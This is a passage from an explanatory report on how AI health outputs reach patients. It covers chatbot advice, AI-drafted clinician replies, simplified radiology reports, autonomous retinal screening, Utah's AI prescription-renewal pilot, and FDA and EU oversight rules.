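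DeVerna and colleagues want companies to let users retrieve their health conversations and share them with a doctor. They also want a system where people can report harmful advice so that it can be investigated. Both would help with individual cases. To estimate how often chatbot advice causes harm, researchers would also need to know how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm, and only the companies have that information.

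Clinicians can reduce the problem by asking patients about their chatbot use. A doctor interviewed by InSight+ (2026) now routinely asks patients whether they consulted "Dr Google or Dr ChatGPT" before the appointment, then goes through the advice with them. Asking takes only a few seconds when the answer is no, but it can't help patients who never make an appointment.

### Benefits, and what people would do otherwise

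The same doctor says that patients' use of chatbots has helped in many consultations, because it leads to more focused conversations and better shared decisions. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, found similar benefits from the patients' side. They asked 25 patients to keep a four-week diary of their chatbot use during their care, and then interviewed them. The patients used chatbots to prepare for talking to clinicians, understand medical terms, weigh up decisions and get emotional support.

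Diaries can record help that a triage test would miss, such as a patient finally understanding a test result. But Cao and colleagues had no comparison group and did not set out to measure whether patients' health improved. They also told the patients at the start that chatbots supplement rather than replace professional care. Other users may never have seen that warning or may ignore it.

Good outcomes are about as hard to count as bad ones. If a chatbot persuades a woman with chest pain to call an ambulance, the hospital will record a heart attack treated in time, but probably won't mention the chatbot. News reports are a poor guide to how often each kind of outcome occurs, because journalists are more likely to report a poisoning than a timely visit to a GP.

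Many people turn to chatbots because they can't get care easily. Nature's *People are turning to AI chatbots to plug gaps in health information* (2026) describes an analysis of chatbot queries that points to shortfalls in health care provision. For someone like the Healthwatch patient who faced a 12-day wait for an appointment, a chatbot should be compared with waiting and searching the web rather than with seeing a GP.

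The Oxford study is less damning than its headline, because people with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people with their usual sources, even with models from 2024. An equal average could still hide harm to some people and benefit to others. If a chatbot leads ten people to go to hospital who would have stayed at home, and ten to stay at home who would have gone, the overall rate of correct decisions might not change.

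The risk is greater for someone who could have seen a doctor but decides against it because of a chatbot's answer, as some people in the King's College London survey did. To find out whether chatbots do more good than harm, researchers could randomly offer half of a group of people waiting for an appointment a current chatbot and the other half the NHS website, then follow both groups for several months. They would need to record missed and delayed diagnoses and unnecessary visits, and save every conversation so a doctor could read what the patient had been told.

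## How to present results to patients through a clinician

Patients in the United States began seeing unreviewed medical results on a large scale in April 2021, when a rule under the 21st Century Cures Act began requiring health systems to make nearly all test results available electronically without delay. Many hospitals used to hold back results that might frighten or mislead people, such as a biopsy that suggested cancer, so that a doctor could discuss them first. Patients can now read that biopsy report alone, late at night, on their patient portal, the website or app where they see their records and write to their care team. These results come from laboratories and radiologists rather than from AI, but they are the closest large comparison for giving AI output directly to patients.

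### Test results that arrive before the doctor's call

Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 8,139 patients and carers at four US academic medical centres for *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*. Of those who answered the question, 95.7% wanted their results as soon as they were available, even if no clinician had reviewed them. Among people whose results were not normal, 95.3% wanted the same.

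After looking at their results, 5.0% of people with normal results felt more worried, compared with 16.5% of everyone else. After adjustment, the odds of greater worry were 2.71 times as high in the second group (99% confidence interval 1.96 to 3.74). That group included people who didn't know whether their result was normal, so the figure for clearly abnormal results could be different.

The survey can't show that waiting for a doctor would have spared anyone this worry, because an abnormal result is also worrying when a doctor gives it over the phone. The survey probably overstates enthusiasm for immediate release, because only 18.8% of those invited took part, all respondents had used a portal, and most were White and well educated.

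*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) uses a national survey from 2024. Of 6,045 adults with recent tests, 58% had seen a result before hearing from a clinician, but only 28% remembered being offered a choice about it. Among those who saw a result first, 66% said they understood it well or very well. That figure was 77% for people who were most comfortable with digital tools and 53% for those who were least comfortable. The other third of those who saw a result first includes people who understood it "fairly well", so not all of them were confused.

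The case for immediate release is that the results are about the patient's own body, and she may need them to prepare questions, seek a second opinion or choose who is with her when she reads them. But she could misread a result and make the wrong decision before anybody can correct the mistake. The Cures Act largely settles this in favour of access, and the survey suggests that most portal users agree.

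The same answer may not suit a model's output. A blood count is a measurement whose error the laboratory knows, and somebody usually ordered it for a reason. In the survey by Steitz and colleagues, 92% of respondents said a nurse or doctor had explained the reason for the test beforehand. A smartwatch's report of "possible depression" is an inference that may well be wrong, and nobody prepares the owner for it. A reasonable compromise is to let patients see their own readings at any time but have a clinician review the inference first. Steitz and colleagues did not ask respondents about that arrangement, and some would surely object to a clinic holding an opinion about their mood that they can't see.

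Letting patients choose when to see their results reduces the conflict. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a systematic review, describes a Dutch portal where patients could set the delay before results appeared. Most chose one day. Some later shortened the delay to prepare for appointments, while others lengthened it because they found the results hard to understand. In another study in the review, carers of children with cancer wanted to hear abnormal results from the child's doctor and regarded the portal as a supplement. Preferences evidently depend on how serious the news might be, so patients and carers are unlikely to want the same setting for every result.

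### Drafts that a clinician approves

Commenting on more outputs would mean more writing for clinicians. Several US health systems now use language models to draft replies to patients' portal messages, and a clinician can send, edit or discard each draft. Clinicians could use the same arrangement to tell patients about a diagnostic model's findings.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In the live pilots that reported usage, clinicians used 12% to 36% of the AI drafts. In one pilot, they used only 2.6% with few or no edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly found that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. Low use may mean clinicians are appropriately selective, but it also limits how much the drafts can help.

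AI-drafted replies have mixed effects on clinicians' workload. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians with drafts spent more time reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. In another, reading and writing times did not change, yet clinicians reported less exhaustion than before the pilot. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at New York University in which drafts saved about 20 seconds a reply. If 20 seconds is 7%, a reply takes nearly five minutes, so one serious correction could use up the time saved on several messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that errors and unnecessary detail can make editing a draft slower than writing a reply.

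The safety of AI-drafted replies matters more than the time they save. In a 2024 *Lancet Digital Health* study, described by Mass General Brigham, GPT-4 wrote 100 invented scenarios about cancer patients and then drafted replies to the patients' questions. Six radiation oncologists assessed the drafts without knowing who had written them. They judged that 58.3% were acceptable to send unedited, 7.1% could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could risk death. With so few scenarios, the 0.6% may be a single judgement. The unsafe drafts usually did not urge the patient strongly enough to seek immediate care.

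If a clinic sent 1,000 replies based on drafts like these and its clinicians missed a third of the 71 risky ones, about 24 would reach patients. This example shows how much depends on the reviewer, but it doesn't estimate the harm that drafts add, because newer models may do better than GPT-4 and doctors' unaided replies contain errors too. In the study, doctors' edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies doctors wrote without one. Some of what they kept was useful patient education, but a doctor who starts from a draft may not think of what it left out.

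*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which tested draft letters to people with cancer, also acknowledges that its workflow relies on the reviewer to catch every critical error, which automation bias may prevent.

Better drafts would help whatever the reviewer does. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages. They preferred drafts from two hospital-managed systems to drafts from Epic, the records company, and thought the hospital's drafts would need less editing. These drafts were more complete and empathetic, but only slightly more correct, so a hospital that chose a system mainly by its overall rating might gain little safety.

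Patients may also want to know that a model wrote the draft. In an experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, 1,455 members of a patient advisory group preferred AI drafts that doctors had lightly edited over replies that doctors had written alone. They were slightly less satisfied when told about the AI, and they preferred the shortest disclosure. A clinic can therefore probably tell patients about the AI without making them much less satisfied.

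### Plain-language versions of reports

Radiologists write their reports for doctors, and a language model can simplify them for patients. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly assigned 803 people to read either a brain scan report or ChatGPT's simpler version of it. Those who read the simpler version scored 5.78 out of 7 on a test of understanding, and the others scored 5.61. Their anxiety scores were almost identical, at 3.24 and 3.23.

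The original report left little room for improvement, since about four in five participants had a degree and the control group already scored well. Participants were also paid 25 cents to read about another person's brain, not their own. A frightened patient with less education might gain more from plain language, or might react more strongly to understanding the news.

Participants who understood the report better tended to be slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18). Alarifi and colleagues suggest that clear language can't relieve the emotional burden without context or reassurance. That may be right, but the correlation doesn't show that understanding causes anxiety, because people who read carefully would both score higher on understanding and react more. The randomized comparison is better evidence, and in it the simpler report slightly improved understanding without raising anxiety.

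Other research on simplified reports has involved few patients. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a meta-analysis, covers 38 studies and 12,922 reports, but only 387 lay people judged them, about ten per study. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* reviews 28 studies in which clinicians supervised the summaries. Patients found the summaries clearer and felt more confident, but that confidence is useful only if the summaries are right, and the amount of correction they needed varied.

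Two planned trials in Dresden are closer to ordinary care. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes how neurosurgery patients will receive a medically checked translation of their documents before a consultation. The main question is whether this improves the conversation with the doctor, which an online test of understanding can't measure.

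### What to show, and how to word it

Before a clinic starts receiving model outputs, it has to decide how to handle each kind. The sorting below is a judgement based on how reliable each kind of output is and how much a delay could harm the patient.

| Treatment | Kind of output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show at once | The patient's own readings, and any instruction to seek urgent help | She has a strong claim to the first, and waiting for the second is dangerous |
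| Hold for review, with a deadline | A possible diagnosis or a change in risk | A clinician can check it against her history |
| Never show | A score that nobody has validated, or that would not change any decision | It can worry or reassure her without good reason |

An unvalidated score doesn't become safe because a clinician sees it first, so most outputs in the last row shouldn't reach the clinician either.

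A patient told "You have a 44% risk of depression" could take it to mean that 44 in 100 similar people are depressed, that she will be depressed 44% of the time, or that her depression is moderate. "Of 32 patients here with this pattern, 14 had depression and 18 did not" is much harder to misread. It also shows how little evidence there is. With 14 out of 32, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 61%, which a patient can't tell from "44%" alone. Comparisons need the same care, because "twice the usual risk" may mean a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

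The message should also say what the result doesn't mean. Every message about a flag should include "This pattern is not a diagnosis", and "no alert doesn't mean you are well" should appear wherever the patient looks for alerts, not only in the setup screens, where Apple puts its hypertension warning. Caveats may not reassure every patient, though. AMIE presented its diagnoses tentatively in the Boston clinic, and one patient still seemed more anxious after reading "lymphoma".

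Indirect evidence supports giving the patient one next step. Participants in the Oxford chatbot study struggled to pick the relevant conditions from the models' suggestions, and a message with five things to try would leave the patient with the same problem. If the clinician has decided that the patient needs a blood test, the message should offer the test and leave the other possibilities for the appointment.

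The patient also needs a person to contact. In the survey by Steitz and colleagues, 12.6% of people who had looked at results said nobody ever contacted them about those results. A name and a direct number would let a worried patient ask questions, but only if that person answers. Telling her truthfully that the nurse will ring on Thursday may be better than giving her a number with a 40-minute queue.

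Urgent findings need a route that does not wait for review. The dangerous GPT-4 drafts mostly misjudged urgency, so a draft can do harm by sitting in an inbox even if a doctor eventually corrects it. According to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, medical assistants or care coordinators usually read patients' messages before a physician does, and clinics are increasingly interested in AI that flags emergencies in those messages. The AI could move a message about chest pain to the top of the list, but it would still miss some emergencies. The portal should therefore show every patient a notice, before they write, to call the emergency number for symptoms such as chest pain.

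### Asking the patient to interpret

A different approach is to change what patients do with an output. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) proposes "reflective interpretability" for people who use AI chatbots for mental health support. Users would think about an output and relate it to their own lives instead of treating it as an instruction.

Pendse and colleagues start their argument from research suggesting that distress makes it harder to process new information and easier to jump to conclusions, and that distressed people may accept advice from an apparent authority as fact. A fluent chatbot can look like such an authority. One user stopped taking her medicine after a chatbot told her she didn't have schizophrenia. A technical explanation might make matters worse by making the answer look more authoritative. According to a study that Pendse and colleagues cite,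 fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI tested whether people could interpret the explanations.

Chatbot designers can adapt four methods from mental health care. In role induction, the chatbot explains at the start what it can and can't do and asks what kind of help the user wants. An advance directive, written before a crisis, records how the user tends to behave during one and who they would like to turn to. Titration, named after the gradual adjustment of a drug's dose, means regularly asking whether the support is helping and offering other styles of conversation. The fourth method lets users report a harmful answer to a team that investigates and replies.

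They acknowledge that distress impairs the reflection they are asking for. Advance directives partly avoid this problem because users write them while relatively well. But a person who is thinking of suicide should get a plain instruction and a phone number, not an invitation to consider several interpretations of her situation. Reflection is better suited to an ambiguous finding, such as a fall in activity that could come from depression, anaemia or a sprained ankle.

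Extra steps may also put people off, since many choose chatbots because they are easy to use. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that showing a model's intermediate reasoning could make users feel manipulated or pathologised. They call for tests of whether the methods increase people's sense of agency without making them less willing to use the support. For now, the proposal is a plausible but untested design idea. A clinic could try a modest version by asking patients "Does this fit how the past month has felt to you?" when it gives them a result.

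### A mood tracker, redesigned

Passive sensing makes all these choices harder because the patient never took a test. Developers of passive sensing tools interviewed by Guhan and colleagues wanted patients to get short summaries matched to what each person can understand, and clinicians to get more detail. They also wanted the displays to show trends over time and which observations had influenced the output. The interviewees mostly work in industry, and their opinions don't show that patients fare better with such displays.

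Suppose the tired 41-year-old woman had started using a tracker through her GP practice in the spring, while she was well. The details here are invented, and a practice would have to set its own. The software stores her sleep, movement and pulse and compares them with her first month of data, so the baseline can't shift as she becomes ill, as the readiness score's baseline did. She can look at the readings whenever she likes, but the app doesn't give her a daily mood score. Once a week it asks how she has felt, before showing her anything that might influence her answer.

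The software raises a flag only when the pattern has lasted 14 days. The practice has 200 patients in the programme, and 20 of them are depressed in a given month. A nurse needs ten minutes to review each flag. The practice compares two thresholds.

| Threshold | Depressed patients flagged | Other patients flagged | Flags that are right | Nurse's time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 44% | 5 hours 20 minutes |
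| Loose | 18 of 20 | 54 of 180 | 25% | 12 hours |

The loose threshold finds four more patients, but each takes an extra 100 minutes of nurse time to find. That could be an excellent use of the time, but the practice has only six hours a month, so it chooses the strict threshold. The tracker will then miss six of the 20 patients, so the practice has to give patients other ways to alert it.

| What sets off the alert | Owner | Time allowed | What the patient sees |
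|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep and movement far below baseline for 14 days | Practice nurse | Two working days | Her readings, but no flag until the nurse has reviewed it |
| "I am getting worse" in the weekly questions | Practice nurse | Next working day | At once, when the nurse will ring and whom to ring sooner |
| Thoughts of suicide reported in the app | Crisis service staffed day and night | Call within 30 minutes | At once, the crisis and emergency numbers |
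| No data for seven days | Receptionist | Two working days | A text asking whether she has stopped using the tracker |
| An alert still unopened at its deadline | Duty GP | Same day | The original instructions stay on her screen |

The urgent alert depends on what the patient reports, because nobody can tell from a drop in movement what she is thinking. The app shows crisis line numbers without locking her out. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which chatbot users felt rejected when safety features cut off a conversation. If the practice can't pay for a staffed crisis service, it has to stop promising a call and state plainly on the screen that nobody reads the answers at night.

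In September, the woman's pattern crosses the threshold. The nurse sees this summary:

"The patient slept 5.9 hours a night over 14 days, compared with 7.0 in April. Steps fell by a third, and resting pulse rose from 60 to 65. The patient's own mood rating fell from 7 to 6 out of 10. Of 32 patients here with this pattern, 14 had depression. Periods, medicines and blood tests were not measured."

The last line prompts the nurse to ring and ask about the woman's periods, which have become heavy. The nurse also asks about her mood and whether she feels safe, discusses the answers with the GP, and edits a draft message that the software has prepared:

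"Thank you for talking to me today. Since April you have been sleeping about an hour less a night and moving less. Of 32 patients here with a similar pattern, 14 had depression and 18 did not, so this is not a diagnosis. Heavy periods can also cause tiredness by making you anaemic. Please come for a blood test on Thursday at 9:20. If you feel worse before then or can't come, ring me on my direct line. In an emergency, ring 999. Sara, practice nurse."

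The woman learns about the possibility of depression from a nurse who has asked about her periods, and she has an appointment. The practice still has to find out whether the arrangement helps. It could compare how long patients wait for a correct diagnosis with and without it, and record how many patients are upset by the calls.

### What the arrangement costs

The clearest drawback is delay. Under the two-day rule, a flag raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait until Tuesday evening. This is tolerable for a pattern that took two weeks to appear, but a woman who has hidden suicidal thoughts from the app would wait just as long. Weekend cover would shorten the wait but leave fewer nurses on weekdays.

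Releasing results to patients immediately also creates work for clinicians. Steitz and colleagues cite an earlier study of its effects, in which patients viewed four times as many results before talking to a clinician and sent twice as many messages within six hours of viewing them. Some of the time a nurse spends reviewing results may therefore replace time spent answering messages from worried patients. The amount will vary by clinic, so a practice should measure both before concluding that mediation takes too much staff time.

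Paternalism is harder to measure. The nurse may know about the software's flag for up to two working days before the woman does. Some patients will find this considerate and others insulting. The practice can ask each patient at enrolment whether she wants flags immediately or after review, and let her change her mind, as the Dutch portal did. Guhan and colleagues report a developer's warning that too much customisation can introduce bias and make a system less reliable, which is a reason to keep some settings fixed. For example, a patient could choose when to hear about a flag but not switch off the crisis numbers.

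Some alerts will also go unread. Suppose the nurse has not opened one alert in 20 by the deadline, and the duty GP misses one in ten of those. If the two failures are unrelated, one alert in 200 stays unread. The share could be higher, because both alerts may go to the same inbox, or both people may be away on the same bank holiday. The escalation should therefore be a call to a phone that somebody has agreed to carry that day.

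## When a system may work without a clinician, and who is responsible

The practice that uses the redesigned tracker has a nurse with six hours a month to review flags. Many places have no such nurse. If the rules there require a clinician to review every output, some patients will get no output.

### The case against mandatory review

All but five Utah counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to a company proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care.

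Where clinicians are this scarce, a system that checks everyone can find more disease than doctors who are more accurate but can see only some of the patients. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes are due for an eye check, and 100 of them have damage that needs attention. The local eye doctors have time to see 400 people, chosen without regard to risk, and detect 95% of the cases among them, so they find 38. A system with 87% sensitivity that checks all 1,000 people finds 87. If it also flags 9% of the other 900, it refers 168 people, and the doctors have time to see all of them. Without the system, the doctors would have to examine about 92% of the patients to find 87 cases.

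Review can also make a good output worse, as some of the physicians' edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses did. Neither argument justifies letting a system work alone if it is unsafe without review. But regulators have already allowed a few narrow systems to work alone, and one of the best studied looks for eye disease.

### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, often has no symptoms until it is advanced, but treatment can prevent much of the vision loss if doctors find the damage in time. Guidelines therefore recommend regular eye checks, which many patients miss.

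In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy in adults without a clinician interpreting the images. A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each retina, one centred on the area of sharpest vision and one on the optic nerve. If the software detects that the photographs are unclear or show the wrong areas, the staff member retakes them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary.

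Once the images are good enough, the software checks them for more than mild retinopathy. If it finds this, the patient gets a referral to an eye doctor. If not, the patient gets an instruction to have another screening in 12 months. If the images never become good enough, the software gives no diagnosis, and the patient needs an ordinary eye examination.

Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin made the reference diagnoses from wider photographs and detailed scans of the retina. Among the 819 participants with complete data, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), against a goal set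 in advance of 85%, and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), against a goal of 82.5%. The company that makes the system paid for the trial.

In a clinic where 10% of patients have more than mild retinopathy, these figures imply that about half of the referrals and more than 98% of the negative results would be correct. Both kinds of error are fairly tolerable. A false alarm leads to a painless eye examination that the patient was probably due for anyway. A missed patient has another chance to be diagnosed a year later, although some patients' eyes will get worse in the meantime.

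Autonomous screening can reach people who would otherwise miss their eye checks. In a 2024 randomised trial called ACCESS, Wolf and colleagues offered 164 young people with diabetes either AI screening during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months. The main advantage of the system is that it screens patients while they are already at the clinic. Of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result, 16 went on to see an eye doctor and nine did not. The trial measured attendance and did not show that screening preserved more of anyone's sight.

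Clinics have been slow to adopt such systems. Wu and colleagues searched US insurance claims up to June 2023 and found that only two kinds of medical AI, for coronary artery disease and diabetic retinopathy, had passed 10,000 claims. That is few for a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. Payment may be part of the reason. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, to create a separate payment category for software services, including retinal AI. The law firm warns that paying per use could encourage overuse, because each extra run of the software costs almost nothing.

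### Utah's prescription pilot

Renewing a prescription is a harder case because no photograph can show whether a drug is still right for a patient. In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement that lets the telehealth company Doctronic use its AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, most of them for long-term conditions. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

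A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions. She then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it works, its side effects, and her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, the software sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

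Utah has since approved three more pilots, including one in which an app from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Both the Doctronic and Nolla pilots reduce physician review in stages. The table compares the stages in the Doctronic agreement with those described for Nolla in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

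| Physician review | Doctronic: renewals of about 190 drugs | Nolla Health: eight acne medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every case, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample, afterwards | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

The first stage has 250 patients for 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug, so it can't show that the AI handles each drug safely. The signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients, although *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, gives it as 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test.

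The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months. TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describe results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. The physicians considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious.

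The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If a second physician had also checked the other 91%, they would probably have objected to some. The choice of figure matters because Nolla must reach 95% agreement with its reviewers to move to the next stage, a threshold Doctronic would meet with 97% but not with 91%.

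Doctors also disagree with one another. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. But they worked for Doctronic and could see the AI's recommendation, which may have swayed them. The state has started an independent evaluation.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reports that outside testers found weaknesses a determined user might exploit, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. A physician authorised every prescription during that period, so the safety record reflects the combined work of the AI and the physicians.

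Evidence from before the launch was thin. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both Doctronic founders were among the researchers, and the study tested urgent care, not the renewal of long-term drugs. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that physicians use the end of a prescription to bring patients in for a check-up, and that automatic renewal removes this opportunity.

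Critics also want the AI to have access to the patient's full medical record. Records of dispensed drugs don't show new kidney disease, a pregnancy or a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, any of which can make a drug the patient already takes dangerous. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), state officials reply that ordinary care often does no better. Covering doctors approve queues of renewals with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring full records could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The officials recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, but let them decline both.

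They concede that the comparison is weaker for chronic disease, where changes over time matter most. They also argue that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but the same memorandum proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and adding physician visits and up-to-date laboratory results for people on certain blood thinners.

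The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it was running, and in April 2026 called for its immediate suspension. The state refused but set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla met with the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

### Six conditions for working alone

A narrow task lets developers test a system on most of the cases it will encounter, and a reference standard makes it possible to check whether its results were right. A safe default means that when the system is unsure, the outcome is harmless to the patient. A route to care is necessary because a correct result doesn't help a patient who can't act on it, as happened with nine people in ACCESS. Monitoring catches a decline in performance after release, and a named responsible party has a reason to pay for that monitoring and can compensate a patient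 who is harmed.

These conditions are a judgement based on a few cases, and no regulator has adopted them as a test, but they separate the systems fairly well.

| Condition | Retinal screening | Prescription renewal | Fatigue tracker | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Partly: one decision, many drugs | No: tiredness has many causes | No |
| Reference standard | Expert graders with better images | Other physicians' opinions | Only what the user reports | Only for selected questions |
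| Safe default | An eye examination | Partly: a refusal can interrupt treatment | Possible, if it shows readings without a verdict | Unreliable |
| Route to care | Referral, which some patients miss | A physician on request | Usually none | Usually none |
| Monitoring | Possible against later eye examinations | In the agreement | Hard without a reference standard | Hard, since the company holds the conversations |
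| Responsible party | The company has said it accepts liability | In dispute | Unclear | Unclear |

Prescription renewal has no fully safe default because refusing is also risky. A patient who suddenly stops taking an antidepressant or a beta blocker can become ill. Offering a short supply while a physician reviews the case would be safer than refusing outright, and pharmacists' emergency refills already work in much this way.

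A fatigue tracker fails mainly because nobody can check its assessment. Its maker could change that by having it report only a sustained rise in resting pulse, which can be compared with an ECG. The message "your pulse has been higher than usual for three weeks, so book a check-up" also includes a safe default, unlike "you are ready to train".

A general chatbot could meet the conditions for some of its work. If a company fixed the response to crushing chest pain in advance, made sure it always gave the emergency number, and tested it on the varied ways people describe such pain, the chatbot could send it without a doctor approving each message. The same chatbot would still fail the conditions for diagnosing patients unsupervised, given how often the Oxford participants left out a decisive symptom. That is a reason not to rely on it as the final authority, but it is not a reason to ban it,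 and people can reasonably use it to prepare for an appointment or understand a word in a letter.

### How US law treats the two audiences

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the FDA's definition of a medical device. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) set out the criteria for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines, and support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently.

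On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency will now generally not enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that suggests a specific drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. A single recommendation is convenient for a busy doctor, but in the crisis-line experiment a direct recommendation, biased or not, influenced clinicians more strongly than a description did.

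Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says the software should supply relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown, so that the professional can review the basis for its output. The exemption therefore depends on whether a doctor could check the output, not on whether doctors have time to check it or how many errors they catch when they do.

DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026) explains that the exemption covers only software for licensed health professionals. Software that advises patients or caregivers about a diagnosis generally remains a device, although the FDA can choose not to enforce the rules. A general chatbot may fall outside the device rules if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis, even if people use it that way. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also note that hospitals' own risk scores are often unregulated, so having a clinician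 as the user doesn't guarantee that a regulator has examined the software.

The FDA updated its separate policy on low-risk general wellness products on the same day. Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026* describes both documents as favourable to innovation. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to limit their claims to general wellness and avoid claims about specific diseases.

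Different rules therefore apply to the two versions of the tired woman's story. A program that reads the practice's records and shows the GP "possible depression", with its reasons, may be exempt. A watch that infers depression from her pulse and sleep is probably a medical device, because it analyses signals and shows the name of a disease to a patient. If the company changes the message from "possible depression" to "low readiness", the watch may qualify as a wellness product, with the same sensors and much the same model. The woman may be no better informed, and she would no longer see the word "depression", which might have sent her to a doctor.

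On 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* (Chen, 2026) reports that a revised version of the decision support guidance replaced the earlier January text on 29 January. The FDA's listing gives only "January 2026", which fits either date.

### Human oversight in the EU

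Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or override an output, and stop the system. Most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device counts as high-risk.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, read the article as ruling out full automation where the risk is too great, and note that it gives little detail on how to make oversight work. The article doesn't say that a clinician must approve each output. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a clinic might satisfy the article by auditing a retinal system and keeping the power to switch it off. Regulators haven't tested that reading on a medical product because the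 duty doesn't apply yet.

A law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, the EU's existing device rules still apply to medical AI.

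### State laws on AI therapy

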